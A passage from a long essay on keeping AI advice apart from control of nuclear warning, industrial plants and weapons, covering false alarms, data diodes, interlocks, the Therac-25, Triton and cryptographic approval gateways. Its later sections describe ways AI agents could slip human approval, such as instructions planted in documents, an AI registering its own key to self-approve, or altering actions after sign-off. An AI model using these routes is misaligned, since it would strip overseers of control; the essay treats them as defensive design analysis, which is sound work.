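Every lock described so far checks whether the order is genuine, but the warning system has to determine whether an attack is under way. A president who mistakenly believes that missiles are on their way can still give a genuine order, and the codes, the two officers and the strong links will all let it through.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The data came from a training scenario that had somehow got into the live warning computers. Officers found the mistake within minutes by directly checking the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

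On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

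In both cases people caught the error because they had information that had not passed through the faulty part of the warning system. The NORAD officers had the raw sensor data. Petrov knew only that the radars had reported no missiles, and he had an idea of how wars start. His judgement was good, but it was a guess, and another officer might have guessed differently. The 1979 check was sounder because it didn't depend on who was on duty.

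### AI in warning and advice

Software has helped with missile warning for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that early-warning systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. A newer NORAD tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also suggests using AI to detect faulty sensors, which makes sense because many false alarms began with a technical failure.

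The latest plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. It wants AI that can make sense of the confusion of missile defence, as Peck (2026) reported in September in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the request, lists the requirements. The software should combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports, issue alerts with a confidence level within five seconds of receiving new data, and connect to automated command systems. The project is for air and missile defence, where the action is to fire an interceptor. But a picture of incoming missiles is useful for other kinds of decision too, and a machine could act on an alert that is already written for machines to read.

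Some invented numbers help show whether better software would make a false alarm less dangerous. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a real attack is one in a million, and that the warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once in a thousand days. An alarm is then real about 0.1 percent of the time. If AI removes nine in ten of the false alarms, this rises to about 1 percent, so the president should still disbelieve the alarm. Now suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack that day is one in a hundred. An alarm is then real about 91 percent of the time with the old software and about 99 percent with the new.

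The political situation matters far more here than the software. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch and still lack the context to judge whether it is a real threat. The "one in a hundred" figure is an estimate made by frightened people, and better sensors will not correct it. A 99 percent confidence level on a screen could easily hide how much of that figure came from an assumption about the enemy.

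Combining the data also means that satellite and radar crews who both work from one model's picture are no longer independent checks on each other. This is a reason to keep at least two kinds of sensor whose raw output reaches a person without going through the same software. It isn't an argument against Pathfinder, which reportedly lets operators assess threats faster and see things they used to miss.

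The other planned use is advice. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that a president would have tens of minutes at best, and possibly far less, to consider the options and choose. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said in 2024 that he wanted to be able to offer a president options in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours. He also said that AI must never make the decision.

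Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command also envisioned using AI to pick the fastest and safest route for an order from the president to the forces. In principle this could be harmless if the program only chooses the route and can neither write an order nor alter one without the crews noticing. Such a program is like the channel that nobody has to trust. The worst it can do is delay or lose the message, which threatens "always" but not "never".

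Neuman insisted on a human in the loop to make sure the data is "exactly right", because corrupted data would corrupt the AI's output. But he wanted AI in the first place because there is too much data for people to process at the necessary speed, so a person in that role can't really check the data before approving it.

### How far upstream

Governments have agreed most easily on the launch decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't binding and has no means of verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), four of the five major nuclear states have made similar political statements but have not agreed on what those statements require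 in practice.

A month later Congress wrote a similar principle into section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the two presidents' position. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, or the "positive human actions" needed to execute a president's decision.

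These correspond closely to the strong links, the authentication codes and the two officers with their switches. The list does not include early warning. The same section mentions early-warning networks as something AI could strengthen, and the campaign group Encode, which helped to develop the provision, reads it as permitting AI there in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The law therefore protects the parts of the system that already had the best locks. It is also a statement of policy, worded as what "should" happen, and sets no test that a particular system could fail.

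Strategic Command's own policy goes further. In a 2025 passage quoted by Mishra and Reiner, the command promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" should include warning and the preparation of options. But the promise requires only that a human be present, and doesn't exclude AI from any of these actions. In the same passage, the command says it will use AI to speed up human decisions.

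Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes the strongest case for examining AI that shapes the information behind a launch decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) considers the danger of automated launch well understood and relatively easy to prohibit, and worries more about AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems, whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers without being labelled as AI-generated. An image-recognition model might count mobile launchers leaving their base, a language model might summarise the reports about it, and a president might hear only that the enemy is preparing to fire. Shanahan wants the government to trace these influences in advance and to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear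 options, because there may be no time to ask in a crisis.

Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' report on a workshop of 30 specialists found that AI was already in parts of the American system, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The accounts differ partly because much of what the workshop counted as AI was older software that follows fixed rules. This difference matters for policy because a ban on "AI" in nuclear warning would either remove programs that have run for decades or have to define AI in a way that excludes them.

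The workshop's participants preferred to sort uses of AI by risk. They put maintenance and the rule-based merging of warning data at the low end, and planning, targeting and decision support at the high end. The Federation recommended keeping AI out of launch authority entirely. The participants were less worried about outputs that people can validate without time pressure. This is a good test, but it is hard to reconcile with their view of early warning as low-risk, because an officer assessing a possible missile attack has very little time to validate anything. The participants also doubted that decision support would necessarily give a president more time to think, since faster analysis could instead lead everyone to expect a faster answer. The Federation therefore wants officials to compare AI with more conventional ways of gaining time, such as a change of doctrine.

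In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to an argument they first made in 2024, that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards, a step that neither the Lima statement nor section 1638 takes.

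One possible safeguard would be to let AI weaken an alarm but never strengthen it. A model could alert the duty officer that a sensor looks faulty or that a track doesn't move like a missile, but evidence of an attack would have to come from separate sensors and people. This follows the logic of the strong link, in which any single doubt stops the process and only a complete, independent sequence lets it continue. It would have helped in the 1983 false alarm if the model had recognised sunlight on clouds. The objection from the "always" side is that an enemy who could fool the model might get a real attack dismissed. For a country with missile submarines hidden at sea, that mistake would delay retaliation without preventing it. A country whose weapons all sit in known silos would find the arrangement much harder to accept.

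## Physical separation in power plants, factories and grids

Sandia's engineers thought their approach could be used for more than bombs. Donnell lists nuclear reactors, hydroelectric dams and electrical grids among the systems that designers could make safe in any accident, including one that nobody had foreseen. Industry has its own safety devices, most of them older and simpler than modern AI. A one-way link lets an analysis program read a plant's data but prevents it from sending anything back. An interlock blocks a particular dangerous action whatever command arrives. A safety instrumented system monitors the process and shuts it down when a measurement reaches a set limit. Of these, only the one-way link separates advice from control of the machinery. Interlocks and safety systems don't check who approved a command, but they limit the damage a bad command can do.

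### A link that only carries data out

The computers that monitor and control physical processes, such as those in the grid's control room, are called *operational technology*. Suppose the program that recommends switching operations runs in a separate office building. It needs measurements from the substations, but an ordinary network cable carries traffic in both directions, so the program may also be able to send them commands. A firewall can block those commands, but it is also software, and somebody can misconfigure it or break into it.

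A *data diode* is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. In the usual design, an optical fibre joins a box on the plant's side to a box on the analysis side. The plant's box turns instrument readings into pulses of light and has no light detector. The second box detects the pulses, turns them back into data for the analysis program, and has no light source. An intruder who took over every computer on the analysis side still could not send data back through the fibre.

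Most network software waits for confirmation that each message has arrived, but no confirmation can travel back through a diode. A program on the plant's side therefore supplies the confirmations, then numbers the messages and sends some of them more than once. The receiving program can detect a gap in the numbers but can't request the missing message. The loss hardly matters for a measurement that repeats every few seconds, but it could matter for an alarm that occurs once.

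The diode is as tamper-proof and simple as Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be, but it protects only the cable it is installed on, not the manufacturer's remote maintenance link. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides remote diagnostic links into those that only monitor the plant, those that can operate it and those that can change its software. HSE also tells companies to consider whether a fault could let a link do more than it is permitted to do. A diode on a monitoring link prevents a fault from allowing someone to control the plant through that link.

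People will also want to restore the return path. If the software recommends new settings for forty pumps every fifteen minutes, typing them in is tedious and causes errors. Eventually someone will carry the settings across on a memory stick or propose a second diode pointing inwards. A second diode makes the link two-way again unless something on the inward path checks each setting.

### Interlocks, and a machine that lost them

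Before electricians work on a power line, they close a grounding switch, which connects the line to the earth. Closing that switch on a live line causes a violent short circuit. In a simple interlock, the current for the grounding switch's motor passes through a contact that moves with the line's breaker. While the breaker is closed, the contact is open, so the motor gets no current and the grounding switch can't close, even if the control room sends the command. When the breaker opens, the contact closes and the motor can run again.

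HSE distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock prevents an operator or control system from taking an action that might start a hazard, and it releases by itself when the condition clears. A trip acts after the process has exceeded its safe limits, and a person normally has to reset it.

A hardwired interlock can enforce only conditions that a contact or sensor can detect, so it suits actions that are always wrong when some measurable condition holds. Many actions an AI system might recommend are wrong only because of facts that no contact or sensor can detect. For example, opening the breaker that feeds the industrial district is electrically safe, so no ordinary interlock would prevent it, even if a clinic on that circuit had lost its backup generator.

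Removing interlocks where they are suitable can be disastrous. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make the X-rays, it used a much stronger electron beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If it was in the wrong position, the strong beam could hit the patient directly.

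*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that on the earlier Therac-20, the computer only made the machine more convenient to use. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this protection and chose not to carry over all of the hardware safeguards. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and several of them died.

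The Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks made the error harmless, and nobody knew about it until after the Therac-25 accidents. Few accidents allow a comparison this close to a controlled experiment, although the two machines differed in other ways.

The operators had little chance of noticing an overdose. They had entered one treatment and the machine delivered another, which is a failure of binding. The beam was too strong for the sensors that should have measured the dose, so they indicated a low dose. AECL was slow to suspect the software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its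 repair had improved safety by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration said the proposed corrections were insufficient and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers ought "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control". They also argue that fixing software errors one at a time could never have made the machine safe, because there is always another error to find.

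In *The Therac-25*, published thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) reported that software was still replacing hardware protection in aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups. A buyer who hears that a machine "has an interlock" should therefore ask whether the interlock would still work if the computer sent the worst possible command.

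### A separate controller that shuts the process down

A refinery's fired heater burns gas to heat oil. An ordinary control system adjusts the gas valve all day to keep the oil at the right temperature. If the gas pressure goes far outside its normal range, the flame may go out or burn too fiercely, and either can cause an explosion. The *safety instrumented system* is a second controller with its own pressure sensor and its own shut-off valve. If the pressure crosses a fixed limit, the controller cuts the power that holds the shut-off valve open, and a spring closes it. A cut cable or a dead battery also closes the valve, in keeping with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

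The standard measure of such a system is its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it will not work when it is needed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, groups these probabilities into four *safety integrity levels*. The limits below follow a table from The 61508 Association (2024), an industry group that promotes the standard.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
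|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose that the heater's gas pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years, and that the safety system fails once in 1,000 demands. The accident rate is then

0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

or one accident in 10,000 years. A probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 is the best that still counts as level 2. The demand rate is realistic as well. HSE does not let companies claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, which works out at one in about eleven years. If the plant relied on an alarm and an operator instead, HSE's typical assumption is that the operator would fail to take the right action one time in ten. The accident rate would then be one in a hundred years.

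One failure in 1,000 demands is harder to achieve than it sounds. A shut-off valve can seize without anyone noticing, because it does nothing until there is an emergency. As HSE points out, the chance that such a hidden fault exists grows until somebody finds and repairs it. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test the system at intervals of T, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. In the Association's example data, one pressure sensor, one controller and one valve assembly together develop about 2.6 hidden dangerous faults per million hours. With a test once a year, that gives

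0.0000026 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.011

or about 1 in 90, which is only level 1. The valve assembly contributes 80 percent of this and the controller less than 1 percent. To reach 1 in 1,000, the plant would have to test everything about once a month or install duplicate valves and sensors.

Those tests also have to happen. Ed Marszal, who runs the American safety consultancy Kenexis, recalls a refinery whose consultants had assumed a full valve test every six months. But the refinery could test the valves only when it shut down, once every four years. By the simple formula, this would make each valve eight times as likely to fail on demand. Luckily, the refinery had two shut-off valves in a row, and a new calculation showed that testing every four years was enough.

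Leveson distrusts such calculations altogether. In every accident involving software that she studied over thirty years, she found that somebody had used a risk calculation to argue that the accident could not happen. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. By 2017 the Navy had gone 54 years without losing a submarine in the programme. Her objection is persuasive for software but less so for valves, because engineers can count how often thousands of similar valves seize. Nobody has comparable data on the mistakes a new AI model will make in a particular refinery, so a probability of failure on demand for such a model would be mostly guesswork.

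### What sharing does to the figure

The one accident in 10,000 years depends on the safety system failing for different reasons from the control system. Suppose that, to save money, both use the same pressure sensor, and that one dangerous event in ten begins because this sensor reads too low. The control system responds by letting in more gas, and the safety system does nothing, because it receives the same low reading. If c is the share of dangerous events that also disable the safety system, the accident rate becomes

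0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.001]

With c at one in ten, this is about 0.01 accidents per year, or one in a hundred years. The safety system is still certified to level 2, but the plant is a hundred times more dangerous than calculated. Even if the shared sensor caused only one dangerous event in a hundred, there would be an accident about every 900 years, because a small common cause still outweighs everything else, as it did with the two reviewers who used the same blurred camera.

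A shared network can be worse, because an intruder who can reach both controllers can turn off the protection first and then create the emergency. For every such attack, c is close to one. The same would apply to an AI agent with permission to change settings in both systems, even if it meant no harm.

AI can also raise the accident rate without touching the safety system. If an optimising program saves fuel by running the heater closer to its limits, and dangerous pressures occur once a year instead of once every ten years, the accident rate rises to one in 1,000 years. Operators might not see this as a problem, because the safety system would shut the heater down as intended each time. A plant that introduces such a program should count these shutdowns and treat a rise as a warning.

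### How separate the rules require it to be

IEC 61511 applies the general standard to refineries, chemical plants and similar industries. According to Marszal, it requires the safety system to be separate from the ordinary control system, but only to the extent that sharing would compromise safety. The two systems may share a sensor or a valve if the company can show that a control system failure would not disable the safety function. Anything in the safety system that could interfere with a safety function must meet the same level as that function. A gas valve that serves three functions at levels 1, 2 and 3 must therefore meet level 3.

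The association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) traces how the separation has shrunk. In the oldest plants, the two systems had separate controllers, networks and engineering computers, often from different suppliers. Designers then added a simple data link between the controllers. Later they put both on one network, and some let engineers program both from one workstation. In the most integrated version, which was still rare in 2017, a single controller runs both sets of functions. Suppliers of combined equipment build in different processors or software to compensate, and outside bodies certify the result. But the association warns that the same team may design and modify both systems. In that case, a certificate for the hardware gives little assurance that the team won't make the same mistake in both.

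One reason given for separating control systems from safety systems applies especially well to AI. Engineers change a control system far more often than a safety system, and separation lets them do so without re-examining the safety system each time. A company that updates its AI models every few months would have a strong reason to keep them out of any equipment that must be re-examined after each change.

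Even well-separated systems usually exchange some messages. Most carry readings out to the operators' screens, and a one-way link can handle them. But Marszal names two signals that routinely travel towards the safety system: a *bypass*, which suspends a safety function, for example during maintenance, and a *reset*, which lets the plant start again after a shutdown. A program with an operator's access to the control system might therefore be able to suspend the protection as well. One remedy he mentions is a hardwired switch, which a person has to operate.

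Nuclear plants follow stricter rules. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), IEEE 603, the main American standard for their safety systems, requires these systems to be independent, isolated and able to survive any single failure. Plants contain several separate sets of safety equipment, called divisions, so that one can fail while another shuts the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts other designs if the applicant shows they are equally safe. Its more recent *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* accompanies a rulemaking that adds the standard's 2018 edition to federal regulations.

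When control rooms moved to digital networks, a report for the NRC found that IEEE 603 and related documents lacked the detail needed to judge whether communicating systems were still independent. NRC staff then wrote further guidance, including a 2007 draft, *Highly Integrated Control Rooms*, which began with the rule that a safety channel must not depend on information from outside its own division. The draft also let simple links that only carry data out of safety equipment skip most of the detailed review. Under the draft, an AI system analysing the whole plant from outside the safety divisions could receive their data, but no safety channel could rely on its conclusions.

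The later version, *DI&C-ISG-04* (2009), also covers *command prioritisation*, the choice between conflicting commands that reach the same pump or valve. If a plant lets AI issue commands, but the last component before the valve always gives priority to the safety system's commands, engineers have to verify only that component and the safety system, and can leave the AI out of the safety case.

### Intruders in the safety system

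In 2017, attackers installed malicious software, known as Triton, that gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They entered the company's office network, then moved into the plant's control network and from there into the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

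The attackers could have stopped the controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency. But their software contained errors, and several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. The investigation of that shutdown uncovered the intrusion. This outcome depended partly on the fail-safe design and partly on the attackers' poor programming. More skilled attackers might have remained in the system until an emergency arose, or caused one.

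The controllers were a separate safety system, as IEC 61511 intends, with their own hardware and function. But the plant lacked a barrier between the office network and the controllers. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, using a one-way gateway for any program that needs their data, and never connecting the safety engineers' workstations to another network. It also recommends scanning memory sticks and discs before using them on those isolated networks.

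The controllers have a physical key switch with a setting that allows engineers to change the program. The FBI also advises companies to control who changes the key's position, audit the keys regularly and display an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode. The key is a small break point for changes to the safety logic, because no software can turn it. But if an engineer leaves it in the programming position for convenience, anyone who later gets onto the network can change that logic.

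### Guidance on AI in control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies much of this experience to machine learning, language models and AI agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries.

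The guidance favors designs that push measurements out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to it. Where the data has to reach business networks, it recommends one-way transfer through an intermediate store that staff can audit. According to the guidance, most language models will probably run on business networks, using exported data, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. Some manufacturers now build AI into their equipment, and it may need an internet connection. The guidance advises buyers to ask whether the product can run without one and to insist on being able to turn the AI off.

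CISA and its partners want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, those should go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They are more wary of AI that adjusts the controls directly, because a problem can grow before the operators notice it. For these systems, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a threshold or conflicts with a separate sensor. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, so that its actions aren't mistaken for those of an operator whose login it uses.

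The firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. HSE took a similar view of much older technology, calling the use of any "learning system" for direct process control novel and asking for a proper assessment of the risks. It is hard to decide what counts as a safety decision, because if an operator approves a language model's advice within ten seconds, the model has in effect made the decision.

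The guidance is voluntary, and many of its recommendations use soft verbs such as "prefer" and "encourage". It does not require a data diode, and a company could follow most of it while letting AI adjust equipment continuously. Under the guidance, however, a plant must be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. This gets harder over time, according to the guidance, because operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

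Physical separation can't stop a person from carrying out bad advice. Suppose a program that advises grid operators sits behind a data diode, so it can't send commands to the control system, and it wrongly recommends opening a district's breaker. The operator reads the recommendation on one screen and opens the breaker from another. The diode has worked as designed, no interlock blocks the command, and no safety system reacts, because nothing has exceeded a limit.

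Retyping at least slows things down. A faulty program can't disconnect forty districts in a second if an operator has to select each breaker by hand. Retyping also gives the operator a chance to check the advice against information the program has not processed. CISA recommends training staff to do this with other instruments and their own senses. For the overloaded line, the operator could read the substation's own meter or telephone someone who can look at the line. At 112 percent of the line's rated load, there will usually be time to do so.

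## Cryptographic break points

An operator who retypes every command can manage a few breakers at a time, but a headquarters that directs dozens of aircraft needs approvals that can travel over the same networks as the software's advice. Cryptography allows this by having the approver attach to each order a number that only the approver's key can produce. The equipment rejects any order without a valid number. A program that controlled every cable and radio in between could delay or lose an order, but it could not forge a new one or alter an old one.

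### Hashes, signatures and groups of keys

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a hash of 256 binary digits, usually written in a shorter notation that mixes numerals and letters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If somebody altered an order at random, the chance of its hash staying the same would be 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

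A *digital signature* ties a hash to a person. The signer has a *private key*, which stays secret, and a *public key*, which anyone may have. Tiny numbers can show how this works in RSA, one of the older methods. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the private key 7, and the hash of the order 5. The signer raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

5⁷ = 78,125 = 33 × 2,367 + 14

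The signature is 14. To check it, the equipment raises 14 to the third power and again divides by 33:

14³ = 2,744 = 33 × 83 + 5

The remainder matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody changes the order and its hash becomes 6, the check still gives 5 and the equipment rejects the order. Signing the new order would require the private key. In this example, an attacker could work out the key by factoring 33, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to be able to factor.

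The equipment holds only the public key, so an enemy who captures a drone still cannot sign orders. If both ends shared one secret key, the enemy would get it from the captured drone.

A private key in an ordinary file offers little protection, because any program that can read the file can sign with the key. A *hardware security module* is a tamper-resistant device that creates the key, keeps it inside and outputs only signatures. Phones and bank cards contain small chips that do much the same. But Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* that such modules are passive. They check the requester's identity, then sign whatever they receive.

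Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe a confused deputy problem. Once an AI agent has an open session with a hardware keystore, the keystore can't distinguish the operator's request from one that somebody planted in a document the agent read. They propose five layers of checks in front of the keystore, which pass only requests that fit what the operator committed to beforehand. Planted instructions succeeded in 18.1 percent of 144 test cases without the layers and in none with all five. This is encouraging, but zero successes in 144 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent.

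At a break point, the AI must be unable to copy the approver's key or make the device use it. A button that a person has to press can meet the second requirement.

*M-of-N approval* means the equipment requires valid signatures from any M people in a group of N. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing each key, each approver is unreachable 10 percent of the time, and all these events are independent.

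| Signatures required | Thief gets enough keys | Too few approvers in reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring signatures from two people makes theft much harder, but with only two keyholders the unit can't act about a fifth of the time. Adding a third keyholder, while still requiring only two signatures, nearly removes that problem and reduces security slightly. This makes it easier to meet both demands that troubled the designers of nuclear locks, that a weapon always work when authorized and never work otherwise. However, the figures assume that keys are compromised independently, and one flaw in a device that all the keyholders carry could expose every key at once.

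### A strike order from proposal to release

Suppose that a drone is to attack the rocket launcher beside the farm building, and that no current can reach its bomb release until a small separate computer closes a switch. The targeting software begins by proposing the whole action:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Release one guided bomb |
| Aircraft | Drone 12 |
| Target | Rocket launcher 417 |
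| Easting | 512340 |
| Northing | 4283170 |
| Valid | 3 May, 14:00 to 14:20 |
| Order number | 88213 |

The easting and northing are distances in metres on a map grid. No details are left to fill in later. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally requires this of actions that AI proposes. Under its scheme, nobody can authorise a plan whose target is not yet specified, and changing any relevant detail afterwards creates a different action that needs its own decision.

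A gateway program that the AI can't modify then puts the order into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed sequence and the numbers in fixed units. Otherwise "512340" and "512,340" would have different hashes despite meaning the same thing, or two computers might read the same text differently. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026) built such a gateway for AI agents that send email and make payments. It refuses any request with an unrecognised field and leaves the AI's explanation out of the data it hashes.

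The gateway sends the standard order to the devices of the commander and a second officer. Each device displays the fields and computes the hash, then signs the hash when its owner presses the button. The order and the two signatures can then travel to the drone by any route, even through the computer that runs the AI.

The drone's verification computer recomputes the hash from the order it received. It checks both signatures against the public keys in its memory and confirms that they belong to two different people. Then it checks that the order names drone 12, that the time is between 14:00 and 14:20, and that it has no record of order number 88213. It records the number as used and only then closes the switch. If the power failed between these last two steps, the order would be lost. With the steps reversed, the same failure could let one order release two bombs.

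Suppose a fault or an intruder changes the northing from 4283170 to 4283670, which moves the aim point 500 metres north. The hash is now different, neither signature matches it, and the switch stays open. Attaching a new hash would not help, because the signatures cover the old one. Resending the original order would also fail, either because its number has been used or because it is after 14:20.

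These checks take almost no time. On a laptop, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built typically took 3.5 milliseconds to prepare a request for approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the answer, excluding network delays and the time a person spends reading. But many commercial products lack such checks. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for running AI agents and could measure how tightly eight of them tied approval to action. In four of those eight, the action could change after a person had approved it.

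The guarantee also depends on which public keys are in the drone. Kodathala and colleagues modeled their system mathematically and used a program called Tamarin to prove that, under certain assumptions, only the approved action could run. When they dropped the assumption that only the approver can register the first key, Tamarin found an obvious attack in which the AI registers its own key and approves its own requests. Whoever loads the keys into the drone therefore has as much power over it as the commander.

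The verification computer checks that the order matches its signatures, but not whether the launcher is still at the farm. If the launcher drives away at 14:05 and a family stops in the same place, the order remains valid for another fifteen minutes.

### People's keys and policy engines

Two people hold the keys in the strike order, but in several designs from 2026, a program called a *policy engine* issues the permission that the equipment accepts. It compares each proposed action with rules that people write, and those rules may require a person's approval in some cases.

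*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes a design in which an AI agent may propose a payment but has no standing authority to make one. A separate program checks the proposal against the firm's rules, then issues a short-lived, single-use token for that exact payment. Gong and colleagues tested three designs against 36 invented attacks. An agent with direct access to the payment system carried out all 36. When the software that runs the agent also did the checking, 20 attacks succeeded, including repeats of earlier payments and payments whose recipient changed after the check. The separate program blocked all 36. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate payments.

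The test used no live AI model, and as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, a result of exactly zero is expected from a check that nothing can skip. The result of 20 is more informative because that design had reasonable rules and stopped payments that were too large or lacked an approval, but could not tie its answer to what happened next.

Wu and colleagues call their version of the token an *execution grant*. It permits one exact action, once. The engine issues it only if all the required evidence is valid, and refuses if any is missing, expired or contradictory. It checks the conditions again when somebody tries to use the grant. The engine has central and local rules, and the local rules can add restrictions but can't loosen the central ones. If a grid company put "telephone the hospital before disconnecting its supply" in the central rules, a control room in a hurry couldn't remove it.

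In tests, the program gave the specified result in 34 prepared cases and 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded, which matters if two copies of a strike order arrive together. But the tests covered only money transfers. Wu and colleagues leave physical equipment to future work and make no claims about speed.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, use one to prove that an agent's request satisfies a policy. In a coalition, an ally could use such a proof to show that its request meets the common rules without revealing its intelligence. Creating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it about 309, including the time to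 start the programs. That is acceptable for planned switching but too slow for a protective relay. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also stress that the proof does not establish whether the equipment will then carry out the same request.

Another approach, described in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), gives the AI agent its own key. A separate program keeps the key in secure hardware, limits what the agent may do, and does the signing. The software around the model reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't misstate where a request is going. A substation could similarly take the breaker's identity from the wiring instead of from the model's text.

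| Design | What releases the action | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala and colleagues | A person's key, usually for each action | The action that runs is the one the person approved | The AI can't reach the gateway or register a key |
| Weng and colleagues | A person's key, once for a whole procedure | Every step fits the signed procedure, in the signed sequence | Staff can write the procedure in advance |
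| Sambrook and Sovio | Signing hardware behind software checks | The key stays in the hardware, and requests fit a stated intent | The operator has stated that intent beforehand |
| Wu and colleagues | A policy engine | One exact action, once, while the conditions hold | The evidence is true, and no other route reaches the equipment |
| Gong and colleagues | A policy engine | The payment made is the one that passed the rules | Every payment goes through the check |
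| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | A gateway that checks a proof | The request satisfies the policy | Everyone trusts the gateway and a one-time set-up |

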